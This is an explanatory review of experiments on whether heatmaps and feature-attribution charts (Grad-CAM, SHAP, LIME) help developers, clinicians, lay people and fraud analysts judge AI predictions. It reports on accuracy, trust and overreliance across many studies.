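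Captions and tags may attract so much highlighting because lettering has many sharp edges. The sanity checks on randomised networks showed that some maps reproduce the image's outlines whatever the network has learned. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) reports a similar experiment, apparently with an AI model instead of people as the judge. For cucumbers, the judge identified the more important concept 60% of the time with Grad-CAM and 52% with Integrated Gradients.

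The husky results and the caption results are compatible. In the husky tests, the classifier did use the background, so a map that highlighted the snow was correct. Neither husky test included a classifier that ignored the snow, so neither could show how often people would have wrongly blamed the snow. The success rate for planted faults therefore overstates how far a developer can rely on a suspicious-looking map, since most features in a real image are not planted.

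### How developers search for faults

Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, watched machine learning practitioners look for faults in an image classifier. Their interface combined saliency maps with other information, including performance figures and text summaries of the visual concepts the model used across many images. Two thirds of the 18 practitioners who tried it identified faults. Others sometimes misread the explanations and settled on faults that were not there, which Balayn and colleagues attribute to confirmation bias. Because people moved freely between several kinds of explanation, it is impossible to tell from the study how much the maps contributed.

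Practitioners interviewed before the study typically formed a hypothesis from one image and then checked it on others, which could lead to confirmation bias. Suppose a bird classifier recognises a gila woodpecker, and the map highlights the cactus the bird is standing on. A developer who already suspects that the classifier relies on the background may look for more cactuses and overlook woodpeckers that it recognised by their wings. Some practitioners asked for statistics instead, such as the share of woodpecker images in which the model had relied on a cactus.

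A few also wanted to know what the model would predict if the cactus were not there. Adebayo and colleagues used a similar test to decide which of their networks were faulty in the first place. They added the tag to images without one and counted how often the prediction switched to the class whose training images had the tag. They called a network faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time and sound if it happened less than 10%. The test doesn't require a heatmap, but someone has to suspect the tag before running it, and removing a cactus from a photograph takes more work than adding a tag.

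## Clinicians reading medical images with heatmaps

Doctors should get more out of a heatmap than people checking dog breeds, because they know what a diseased lung or a brain tumour looks like. If a map for pneumonia highlights a collarbone, a radiologist can see that something has gone wrong. Müller found few studies that tested experts in the subject of the images, so the well-run experiments with clinicians matter a lot.

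### Neurosurgeons grading brain tumours

Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, separated the effect of the heatmap from the effect of the AI's answer. Thirty-five neurosurgeons in Canada, 21 of them still in specialist training, each read up to 25 MRI scans and decided whether the tumour was a glioblastoma (the most aggressive kind of glioma) or a lower-grade glioma.

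The surgeons assessed every scan three times, first alone, then after seeing the AI's grade, and finally after seeing a SmoothGrad heatmap over the scan. Jin and colleagues had compared 16 attribution methods and picked SmoothGrad because it was the most faithful to their network. The AI was right on 22 of the 25 scans.

| | Alone | With the AI's grade | With the grade and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
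| Average accuracy | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was right (670 decisions) | 576 | 612 | 616 |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong (89 decisions) | 39 | 47 | 46 |

Seeing the AI's grade significantly improved the surgeons' accuracy. The heatmap added less than a percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.35). The surgeons did not significantly outperform the AI's 88% accuracy with either kind of help.

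The surgeons were already fairly selective about following the AI before they saw a heatmap. When they had disagreed with it, they switched to its answer in 36 of the 94 cases where the AI was right (38%), but in only 8 of the 50 where they had been right themselves (16%). Their own knowledge evidently helped them judge, to some extent, when to keep their answer. Adding the heatmap, which was meant to improve that judgment, reduced the number of wrong grades they accepted only from 47 to 46.

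The surgeons rarely changed their answers after seeing the heatmaps. They changed 13 of 759, and 4 of those 13 changes were for the worse. That is 31%, compared with 18% of the changes they made after seeing the AI's grade, but 13 changes are too few to show that heatmaps mislead people.

The design may have made the heatmap look less useful than it is. The surgeons had already committed to an answer twice before they saw it, and the AI was wrong on only three scans. But the surgeons were specialists doing a familiar task, and the attribution method was carefully chosen, so this was about as favourable a test as heatmaps have had.

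The surgeons also rated how well each map matched their own clinical judgement, from 0 to 10. The average was 6.1, but the surgeons disagreed widely about every map. One map for a correct grade scored 3.1, while one for an incorrect grade scored 4.1. A surgeon who dismissed the AI whenever its map looked odd would have rejected some correct grades.

Jin and colleagues think the heatmaps failed because they gave no explicit reasons and described no clinical features. They point to a similar result in an earlier study of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, where doctors became more accurate when they saw the AI's answer but did not improve further with a heatmap added.

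### Marked regions and "simple trust"

The ChestAId experiment, published in 2024, was larger. In it, 220 US physicians (132 radiologists and 88 in internal or emergency medicine) each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a fictitious AI called ChestAId. The advice was right on six X-rays and wrong on two. The researchers took the advice from an earlier study, and three radiologists prepared the explanations.

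Some physicians saw boxes on the patient's X-ray around the areas that had supposedly led to the AI's diagnosis. The others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease to compare with the patient's. Everyone looked at the patient's X-ray before seeing the AI's advice, which they could then accept, edit or reject.

| | Marked regions | Comparison image |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
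| Accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Physicians did significantly better with marked regions when the advice was correct. The difference was not significant when the advice was wrong, but the experiment included only 429 readings with wrong advice and could have missed a modest effect. Wrong advice greatly reduced accuracy in both groups, and physicians who received it reached the correct diagnosis only about a quarter of the time.

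When the advice was correct, much of the advantage of marked regions came from two of the eight cases. For a rib fracture, 64% of physicians with marked regions got the diagnosis right, against 46% with a comparison image. For a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest, the figures were 97% and 80%. Over the other six cases combined, they were 96.6% and 92.9%. A rib fracture can be a faint line that is easy to overlook, so a box around it may simply help a doctor find it. This fits Müller's view that maps should help most when the hard part is knowing where to look.

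The researchers proposed that marked regions work partly through "simple trust", meaning relying on the AI without checking it. They measured it by how fast a physician's diagnosis moved toward or away from the AI's advice. Roughly speaking, a physician who fully accepts the advice after 20 seconds scores 100 ÷ 20 = 5, and one who accepts it after 25 seconds scores 4. Quick rejection gives a large negative score, and slow decisions of either kind give scores closer to zero.

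Simple trust, a measure that combines agreement and speed, was higher with marked regions, both when the advice was right and when it was wrong. The researchers warned that marked regions could therefore increase overreliance. But looking at a box probably takes less time than comparing two X-rays, and accuracy with wrong advice was nearly the same in both groups. The higher score may therefore mean only that physicians with marked regions worked faster while making about as many mistakes.

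The physicians did not seem to notice any of this. The type of explanation did not significantly affect how useful they found the advice or how confident they were in their diagnoses.

The experiment provides limited evidence about heatmaps for two reasons. The boxes came from radiologists who knew what the X-rays showed, so they are the best an attribution method could produce, and a real heatmap might highlight the wrong area or spread over half the lung. The experiment also had no advice-only condition. When the advice was right, physicians did better with marked regions than with comparison images, but they might have done just as well with the advice alone.

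Gaube and colleagues made that missing comparison in 2023, also with chest X-rays. Physicians who were not radiologists diagnosed more accurately when correct advice came with annotations on the image than when it didn't. This is some of the best evidence that marking a region can help a clinician. But the result applies only to correct advice, and when all the advice is correct, anything that makes people more willing to accept it will raise their scores.

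### Catching an AI that is wrong

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians deliberately biased AI models to test whether heatmaps would help them notice the bias. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read nine case descriptions, based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, and made a diagnosis for each. Six of the cases came with an AI model's predictions, and half of the participants also saw heatmaps with those predictions.

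Clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate with an ordinary AI and its heatmaps than without AI. That gain includes the benefit of seeing the AI's answer, so it cannot all be attributed to the heatmaps. With a biased AI, accuracy fell sharply, and heatmaps did not restore it.

The faults were visible in the heatmaps, which highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Bone density was an irrelevant feature like the snow in the husky classifier test. The graduate students in that test usually spotted the snow, so why did clinicians not use a similar clue?

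The difference between the tasks probably matters. The students had to say how the classifier worked, whereas the clinicians had to diagnose a patient and saw only six AI predictions. The images may also have made it harder for clinicians to tell what the AI had responded to. Snow appears beside a wolf, but on a chest X-ray the ribs overlap the lungs, so heatmap colour over a rib also covers lung tissue, and a clinician could easily assume that the AI had responded to the lung.

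Heatmaps also did not help radiologists reading mammograms in an experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023). The 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions, and heatmaps did not reduce their overreliance on wrong AI suggestions, even with numerical information added. As in the ChestAId experiment, the researchers designed the explanations by hand, so a poor attribution method cannot explain the result. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of how clinicians evaluate explanations.

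### Heatmaps shown before the answer

Clinicians usually see a heatmap together with the AI's diagnosis or after it. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching and trust*, showed the heatmap before the diagnosis, so participants had to interpret it without knowing what the AI had concluded. The 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers looked for fractures and other abnormalities in X-rays of the arm and hand, first unaided, then with a Grad-CAM heatmap, and finally with the AI's diagnosis and its confidence.

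The AI had done well on its original test images, but it was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the experiment.

| Average accuracy | No AI | Heatmap | Heatmap and AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examinations | 52.2% | 52.8% | 60.6% |
| AI right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |

On examinations the AI got right, accuracy did not change until people saw the answer. On examinations that contained an abnormality, the heatmap significantly reduced average accuracy, from 65.9% to 57.6%. Some people may have correctly noticed a fracture and then doubted it when the heatmap highlighted another area, but the experiment cannot confirm this.

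The AI's answer may not account for all of the gain at the last stage. People judged each image separately at the first two stages but judged the whole examination, which had two or more images, at the last, so some of the gain may have come from seeing every view. The study also had no group that saw the answer without having seen the heatmap.

Working alone, participants were more accurate on the examinations that the AI got wrong than on those it got right. They could therefore have gained a lot by knowing when to ignore it, but their accuracy on the examinations it got wrong fell when they used it. Students said the heatmap changed their minds in 23.5% of cases and the AI's answer did so in 32.7%, compared with 14.3% and 19.3% for qualified radiographers.

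Trust fell in both groups during the experiment, from about 4 out of 5 to a little over 3. This was reasonable given how often the AI was wrong, but general distrust did not help participants identify which of its answers were wrong.

Each participant read only three examinations, and over 40% used a mobile phone, which is poorly suited to finding hairline fractures. The low scores are therefore weak evidence of how radiographers perform at work. The comparison between stages is more useful, particularly the finding that a heatmap without an answer did not improve overall accuracy.

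### Trust and accuracy in 51 studies

Ud Din and colleagues collected 51 studies, published up to November 2025, in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI systems for medical images. Attribution methods appeared in 37 of them, and Grad-CAM was the most common. The median study had 10 participants, and the reviewers rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias.

The table shows results from studies that measured each outcome explicitly. It covers every type of explanation. "Safety" mainly means whether clinicians avoided accepting wrong predictions.

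| Outcome | Studies | Better | Mixed | No effect | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions or diagnostic accuracy | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The review's 23 positive results can't be used as a count of studies in which the explanation improved diagnosis, because the review accepted comparisons with clinicians who had no AI at all. One of its examples of a positive effect is the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% in the experiment by Jin and colleagues, and nearly all of that rise came from the AI's answer. The results therefore don't establish that explanations improve diagnosis about as reliably as they improve trust.

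The review stresses that the better-controlled studies of attribution maps are less encouraging. In one, 16 orthopaedists were no more accurate when coloured saliency maps accompanied the AI's predictions. In another, Rezaeian and colleagues (2025) had 28 clinicians diagnose breast cancer with increasingly detailed displays. The clinicians were less accurate with maps of the tumour's location than with the simplest AI support. They also found the more detailed displays harder to understand, and their trust did not change.

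Higher trust is desirable only if clinicians still reject the AI's wrong answers, but only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested safety. Two of the six had positive results, and both used displays designed to make clinicians weigh alternatives or contrasting arguments.

Clinicians do not always like heatmaps. Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, showed 47 neurosurgeons an image from pituitary surgery in which an AI had supposedly outlined the important structures. The surgeons rated five kinds of additional information. Saliency maps had the lowest average score, 3.6 out of 5, and maps of the AI's certainty had the highest, 4.2.

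One surgeon complained that with a saliency map "you know it is looking there but not whether it's confident about its predictions". Others objected that the map emphasised the most obvious structures instead of the borders between them, where surgery is most dangerous. The displays were mock-ups and the surgeons made no decisions with them, so the results describe only their preferences. Still, a heatmap does leave out the model's confidence, which a surgeon would want to know.

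Ud Din and colleagues see more promise in explanations based on examples or named clinical concepts than in attribution maps. In prostate MRI, ten radiologists rated attribution maps poorly and complained that the maps highlighted the wrong places, while seven radiologists in another study responded well to an interactive system that used clinical concepts. In a third study, clinicians' accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% when they saw similar cases.

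There is also little evidence for these alternatives. The largest supporting experiment the review cites had 118 participants, who were not medical experts, and its main results concerned understanding, trust and satisfaction. The ChestAId physicians did worse with comparison images than with marked regions when the advice was right. In a study of six clinicians, explanations based on named features and typical examples increased their confidence in wrong predictions as well as right ones.

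### Three radiologists and 912 images

Some small studies report large benefits from heatmaps. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, Nady, Salem and colleagues (2026) had three radiologists assess 912 CT images for lung cancer, first without Grad-CAM maps and then with them. Accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and reading time fell by about 25%.

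The radiologists always saw the heatmaps on their second reading. Anyone who reads the same images twice may correct some mistakes and work faster the second time, with or without a heatmap. A fairer design would have shown the heatmaps on the first reading for half of the images, or included a second reading without heatmaps.

The maps also came from a very accurate network, a version of which classified 905 of 912 images correctly in one test. If a map reveals the network's conclusion, a radiologist can reach almost perfect accuracy by following it. The experiment can't rule this out because it had no condition in which radiologists saw the network's conclusion without a map.

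The radiologists probably read far fewer independent cases than images. The network's test set also contained 912 images, 38 from each of 24 patients. If the radiologists read the same set, as seems likely, the 3.2-point improvement amounts to about 30 images per radiologist. That is fewer than the 38 from each patient, so a radiologist could in principle have gained all 3.2 points by changing their opinion about a single patient.

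The heatmaps may have helped, but the experiment can't separate their effect from the effects of a second look and an accurate network.

### Use in hospitals

In an experiment, clinicians know their decisions are being studied, and no patient depends on the result. Carlile and colleagues (2020) deployed an AI for detecting COVID-19 pneumonia in an emergency department, where 45 physicians saw its predictions and Grad-CAM heatmaps while treating patients. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the physicians did not change their diagnoses, even though the model was highly accurate.

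The physicians saw the predictions and heatmaps together, so the deployment does not isolate the effect of the heatmaps. They may have found the heatmaps unpersuasive, or they may have had little use for the AI at all. Emergency physicians can examine the patient and order other tests, and they may have reached a diagnosis before seeing the AI's output.

By contrast, Ud Din and colleagues report that a more recently deployed system, which graded narrowed neck arteries on ultrasound and explained its output in real time, significantly improved diagnosis at three centres in 2025. The two systems differed in the disease, the type of scan and how clinicians worked with them, and any of these could explain the different results.

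## Lay participants deciding from tables with feature contributions

A contribution chart is more specific than a heatmap, because each bar names a column and shows the direction and size of its effect on the prediction. Most people understand columns such as age, occupation or square footage without training. If attributions help lay people judge AI advice, experiments with tables are likely to show it.

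### Apartment prices with visible weights

The largest set of experiments comes from Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, who preregistered all four and recruited 3,800 online workers. Participants estimated what apartments in one New York neighbourhood had sold for, with help from a linear model. The simpler version of the model used two features:

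$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000$$

In the first experiment, 1,250 people were split into five groups. Two groups had a model with two features, two had a model with eight, and the fifth had no model. For each model, one group saw its weights and its prediction, and the other saw only the prediction (the advice-only condition). Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including the number of bedrooms.

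After ten practice apartments, participants worked through twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were significantly better than the other groups at guessing its predictions. But on the ten ordinary apartments, they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's output (p = 0.5). On average, all four groups with a model estimated prices better than the group without one, but worse than the model itself.

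Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose the last two apartments to make the model fail. One was real, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and the other was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced both far too high. On the invented apartment, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who saw only the prediction (p = 0.003). On the real one, they were no closer to the model's price, but in an unplanned analysis their estimates were further from the sale price. People with no model did better on that apartment than people with one.

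A person can use the weights to work out the model's prediction by arithmetic. To spot the model's mistake, they have to notice that the apartment has too many bathrooms for its bedrooms. The weights don't help with that, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from it.

They also considered anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in mind. Participants could still see their guess of the model's prediction while they estimated the price. People who saw the two-feature model's weights tended to guess its prediction accurately, so the number they could see was high. People who saw only predictions guessed lower, apparently because they assumed the model would account for the odd layout.

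Three further experiments help to separate these explanations:

- With 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical US levels, the results were much the same.
- Another 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they heard about the model. The weights then did no harm on the odd apartments. They also made no significant difference to how far people moved from their first answer towards the model's.
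- A final 800 people did not have to guess the model's prediction. Some of them saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the weights again stayed closer to the inflated prices. With it, there was no significant difference.

Distraction is the better explanation for the harm in the last experiment. Participants made no guess, so they could not have anchored on one. However, the message included an instruction to take the layout into account as well as a cue about where to look.

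### An accurate chart for a wrong price

Participants in these experiments saw weights rather than Shapley values, but for a linear model a feature's marginal Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average. The ten practice apartments had an average of 1.2 bathrooms and 902 square feet, which gives a baseline of $1,062,000. The table shows the resulting charts for two real apartments from the experiment.

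| | One bedroom, two bathrooms, 750 square feet | Two bedrooms, two bathrooms, 1,140 square feet |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $1,062,000 | $1,062,000 |
| Contribution of bathrooms | +$280,000 | +$280,000 |
| Contribution of size | −$152,000 | +$238,000 |
| Model's prediction | $1,190,000 | $1,580,000 |
| Sale price | $649,000 | $1,750,000 |

One prediction is 10% too low and the other is 83% too high, yet both charts describe the model perfectly. In each chart, the scores add up to the prediction and have the right signs. They also look reasonable, since an extra bathroom should raise the price and a small floor area should lower it.

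The model has no column for bedrooms, so the chart has no bar for them, although participants can see "1 bedroom" in the list of facts. All the ordinary two-bathroom apartments in the experiment had at least two bedrooms, so the $350,000 per bathroom probably includes some of the value of the bedrooms that usually come with it. The one-bedroom apartment gets the same +$280,000 even though it lacks the extra bedroom.

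Adding a bar for bedrooms might not solve the problem, because the eight-feature model included bedrooms and also overpriced this apartment. A linear model adds the same amount for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it cannot adjust the price when the two are mismatched. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a separate model to warn people about unusual cases.

### Contributions and confidence scores

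Sometimes a model's lack of a fact hardly matters. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) asked online workers whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each person, answered, and then decided whether to keep their answer or use the AI's. They gained 5 cents for each correct decision and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

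Half of the 72 participants in the main experiment had a model that did not use marital status, the most important of the eight facts. The researchers told them that the model lacked this fact and labelled its row "extra information for you". These participants used the AI's answer about as often as the others did, which was reasonable because the model was 83% accurate without marital status and 84% accurate with it. The other facts evidently contained much of the same information. To benefit from information the model lacks, a person also has to know whether it changes the answer.

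None of those 72 people saw a contribution chart. Zhang and colleagues recruited nine more people and showed them the AI's answer with a bar chart of Shapley values. They compared this group with two groups of nine from the main experiment. One had seen only the AI's answer, and the other had also seen a confidence score, worded as the number of times out of ten that the model is right about similar people.

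People who saw confidence scores switched to the AI's answer significantly more often than either other group, mostly when the AI was very confident. People who saw charts switched about as often as people who saw only the AI's answer (p = 0.66), however confident the AI was. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the three groups, and if anything the charts made it slightly worse.

The experiment had nine people in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm from the charts. The result for confidence scores is more reliable because the same pattern appeared across all 72 people in the main experiment.

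In principle, participants could tell how uncertain the AI was by adding up the lengths of the bars in the charts. If the bars for a high income and the bars for a low income almost cancel out, the prediction is a close call. Zhang and colleagues doubt that people without training would think of adding up the bars. They give two examples of uncertain predictions in which marital status was the main reason for predicting a high income. This reason is sensible and would appear just as often when the AI was sure, so it wouldn't alert participants to the uncertainty. Some participants may also have ignored the charts. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that people often spent little time on explanations in a task about students dropping out.

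Confidence scores did not make people more accurate either. The AI was right on 75% of the cases, many of which it was uncertain about, and people working alone were right on about 65%. People were less accurate than the AI even on the uncertain cases, so they usually had no better answer when they had reason to doubt the AI's.

Other comparisons also found little benefit from explanations. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021) compared decisions made without AI, with a prediction alone and with an explained prediction. Predictions tended to improve accuracy, but the study found no conclusive evidence that explanations improved it further. People had some ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones, and explanations did not significantly change that ability. In the think-aloud study by Chen and colleagues, feature-based explanations led people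 to follow wrong predictions, while showing them similar examples made this less likely.

### Lending with contributions, and then without them

Contribution charts can also lead people to reject good advice. In *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023), 607 lay people played an investment game. In each round, the participant could keep 10 units of money or lend them to a borrower. If the borrower repaid, the participant's money doubled. Otherwise, the participant got nothing. The borrowers were real people who had made their choices in an earlier study. Participants saw ten traits of each borrower, such as patience, competitiveness and whether the borrower had older siblings.

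Participants made ten decisions alone, then 20 with an AI's prediction of whether the borrower would repay, and then the original ten again without the AI. In the middle stage, one group saw only the prediction and the other also saw LIME scores for the ten traits. Nobody learned the results until the end.

| Correct decisions | Before the AI | With the AI | After the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
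| Prediction and LIME scores | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

People with LIME scores did significantly worse than people with the prediction alone, both while they had the AI and afterwards. Most of the difference involved very competitive borrowers. The scores correctly showed that competitiveness lowered the model's estimated chance of repayment. When the AI still predicted that one of these borrowers would repay, people with LIME scores refused to lend 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for the other group. Their decisions in these cases were right only 53.5% of the time, compared with 78.9% for the other group, which implies that nearly every refusal was a mistake.

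The AI's prediction already took competitiveness into account, so someone who saw a long negative bar for it and marked the borrower down was in effect counting the trait twice. The two groups expected the AI to be about equally accurate, so lower expectations of its accuracy do not explain why people with LIME scores overrode it.

Bauer and colleagues also estimated how much weight participants gave each trait. Seeing only the AI's predictions caused no significant lasting change. After seeing LIME scores, participants gave competitiveness about two and a half times as much weight as they had at the start, and patience 59% more, even after the AI was removed. Both traits were important to the model, and participants had already been judging them in the same direction as the model.

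Participants had relied on agreeableness more than on any other trait, but the scores showed that it hardly affected the prediction. They gave it less weight while the scores were on the screen, then went back to relying on it as before. Participants therefore learned from the scores mainly when the scores matched what they already believed.

### The role of domain knowledge

People who know a subject should be better at judging whether a model uses its features sensibly. *Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) compared a task most people feel they know something about with one they do not. For the first, 782 people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and for the second, 561 people predicted whether spruce or fir was the main tree in an area of forest. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about reoffending than about forests.

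Participants made 32 predictions, each time giving an answer before and after they saw the AI's. They saw the AI's prediction either alone, which was the advice-only condition, or with one of four explanations:

- the overall importance of each feature to the model
- the contribution of each feature to this prediction
- similar cases from the data
- changes to the case that would reverse the prediction

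Wang and Yin judged the explanations by whether they helped people understand the model, recognise when it was uncertain and trust it to the right degree. Feature contributions met more of these aims in the reoffending task than in the forest task, where many of the explanations met none.

This is the best evidence that domain knowledge matters for lay people, and each condition had many more participants than in the income experiment. But the reoffending and forest cover tasks differ in much more than familiarity. Their tables have different columns, and people may find prior convictions easier to interpret than a description of the terrain. People can also feel knowledgeable about a task without being good at it. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) lists reoffending among the tasks in which people with AI help seldom outperform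 the AI alone.

Dikmen and Burns tested the effect of domain knowledge more directly in *The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI* (2022). Non-experts chose investments with an AI assistant in a simulation of peer-to-peer lending, and only some of them had access to knowledge that expert decision makers had identified as useful. Those who had it relied less on the assistant when it was wrong. They also trusted it less, and their overall investing performance did not change.

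Dikmen's *A Cognitive Work Analysis Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence* appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. The 60 participants were in three conditions, with the knowledge shown on a separate display, built into the assistant or absent. In this account, people with the knowledge did perform better, so the effect on performance is uncertain. The experiment had no advice-only condition to isolate the effect of the AI's explanations. It suggests that knowledge can reduce overreliance, but it does not show that contribution charts help people who have that knowledge.

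In Bauer and colleagues' other experiment, 153 property professionals estimated asking prices for apartments in Frankfurt and Cologne with no AI, with an AI's prediction, or with the prediction and SHAP values. Before and after making these estimates, they said how much they thought location, a balcony and the local share of Green voters added to the price per square metre. Those who had seen SHAP values changed these figures by €299 on average, compared with about €165 in each of the other groups, so the SHAP values influenced experienced people too.

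When professionals were confident in their original view, SHAP values that supported it affected their later view about three times as strongly as values that contradicted it. When they were less confident, the difference was not significant. Knowledge should help people recognise a model's mistakes, but confidence in that knowledge can also stop them from learning from the model when it is right and they are wrong.

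The professionals also applied what they had learned to a market where it may not have been valid. At the end, without help, they priced an apartment in Chemnitz, a smaller eastern city with a very different housing market. When the district had few Green voters, those who had seen SHAP values gave an average of €3,140 per square metre, compared with €5,141 among those who had seen only predictions. When it had many, the averages were €6,092 and €4,600 respectively, though the evidence for that difference is weaker. Overall, the two groups' estimates did not differ significantly in accuracy.

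Domain knowledge may matter most when it includes something missing from the table. *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, a study of small business lending, finds that loan officers add more to AI recommendations when they collect and use more soft information, meaning impressions and local knowledge that are hard to record as numbers. A contribution chart can't show whether the model lacks such information, just as it could not show the missing bedroom.

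Explanations may be more useful for deciding which cases to hand over to an AI. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which experts could make a prediction themselves or delegate it. Those who first received an explanation of the AI's overall logic became better at judging their own ability, and they delegated more often and more effectively. The benefit appeared mainly when the explanation showed that the AI's logic differed from their own. Unlike a contribution chart, the explanation was global, and people saw it before starting work rather than beside each case.

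## Fraud analysts, surgeons and intensive care doctors using feature contributions

Fraud software at online shops usually decides the clear cases automatically. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes a large retailer whose model approved 82% of orders and rejected 3%. Analysts reviewed the remaining, uncertain orders, using details such as the billing and shipping addresses, the items ordered and the card's history.

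Contribution charts ought to work well here, because analysts know from experience what fraud looks like.

### Eight versions of one chart

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants. The cases came from five datasets: card payments from a real fraud system, two sets of credit records, income records, and health measurements from pregnant women. For each case, participants decided whether there was a risk. They also rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and the explanation as clear or confusing.

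The screen showed the model's risk score, the raw data and a bar chart of the four largest Shapley values. Software turned the chart into short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". The eight versions differed only in how they defined an absent feature, which can change the size and even the sign of a bar.

Every participant also reviewed cases without an explanation. The paper doesn't describe the screen for these cases, but the researchers kept the rest of the interface fixed, so participants presumably still saw the risk score. If so, this was an advice-only condition.

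The study reports its results as odds ratios. The odds of a right decision are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so someone who gets 70 of 100 cases right has odds of 70 to 30, or 2.33. A ratio of 1.19 multiplies those odds by 1.19, which raises the number of right decisions to about 74. A ratio of 0.76 lowers it to about 64, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. In the table, the ratios for accuracy and confidence compare each version with showing no explanation, and those for clarity compare it with the average explanation.

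| Source of the missing values | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Column averages | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Random values within each column's range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Real cases (marginal) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Real cases, with each column drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Similar real cases (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Cases altered to change the prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
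| Real cases with predictions in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No version reliably improved accuracy, but the study cannot rule out a useful gain. The margin of error around the best ratio, 1.19, runs from about 0.8 to 1.7, so someone who scored 70 without the chart might score between 66 and 80 with it. A typical review took 0% to 16% longer with the charts, depending on the version.

Three versions did increase confidence, raising the odds of a higher rating by about 50% to 60%. Someone who would otherwise have reported strong confidence in 50 of 100 cases would report it in about 60.

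Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a serious risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it. Greater confidence without greater accuracy is a bad sign, but not direct evidence of that bias. The researchers measured accuracy over all the cases, not how often people followed a wrong score. People could also have become surer of decisions they would have made anyway.

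Automatic scores poorly predicted which versions participants found clear. The version that filled in zeros did best on the deletion test of faithfulness, but participants found it the most confusing. The version that used cases with chosen predictions did best on the insertion test and concentrated its scores on the fewest features. Participants rated it the second most confusing, although developers often assume that such short explanations are easier to follow. The version participants found clearest was not among the three that clearly raised confidence.

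Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts. They completed a typical review about 12% faster than the others but were no more accurate. Two thirds of the participants already knew about Shapley values, but for four of the five datasets, only 10% to 13% said they knew the subject. The study is therefore better evidence about technically trained people than about experts in the subjects they were judging.

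### Two experiments with the same three analysts

Two earlier experiments used only professionals. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) had three fraud analysts review 1,300 uncertain orders. The analysts first saw only the order data, then the data with the model's score, and finally both with an explanation. Each explanation listed the six features with the largest attribution scores, calculated by LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees.

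Seeing the score made the analysts 25% faster, but their accuracy fell from 62% to 51%. Half of the orders were fraudulent, so random guessing would have been about as accurate. With explanations, accuracy rose to between 57% and 60%. Jesus and colleagues described this as an improvement over the score alone, although the difference was not statistically significant.

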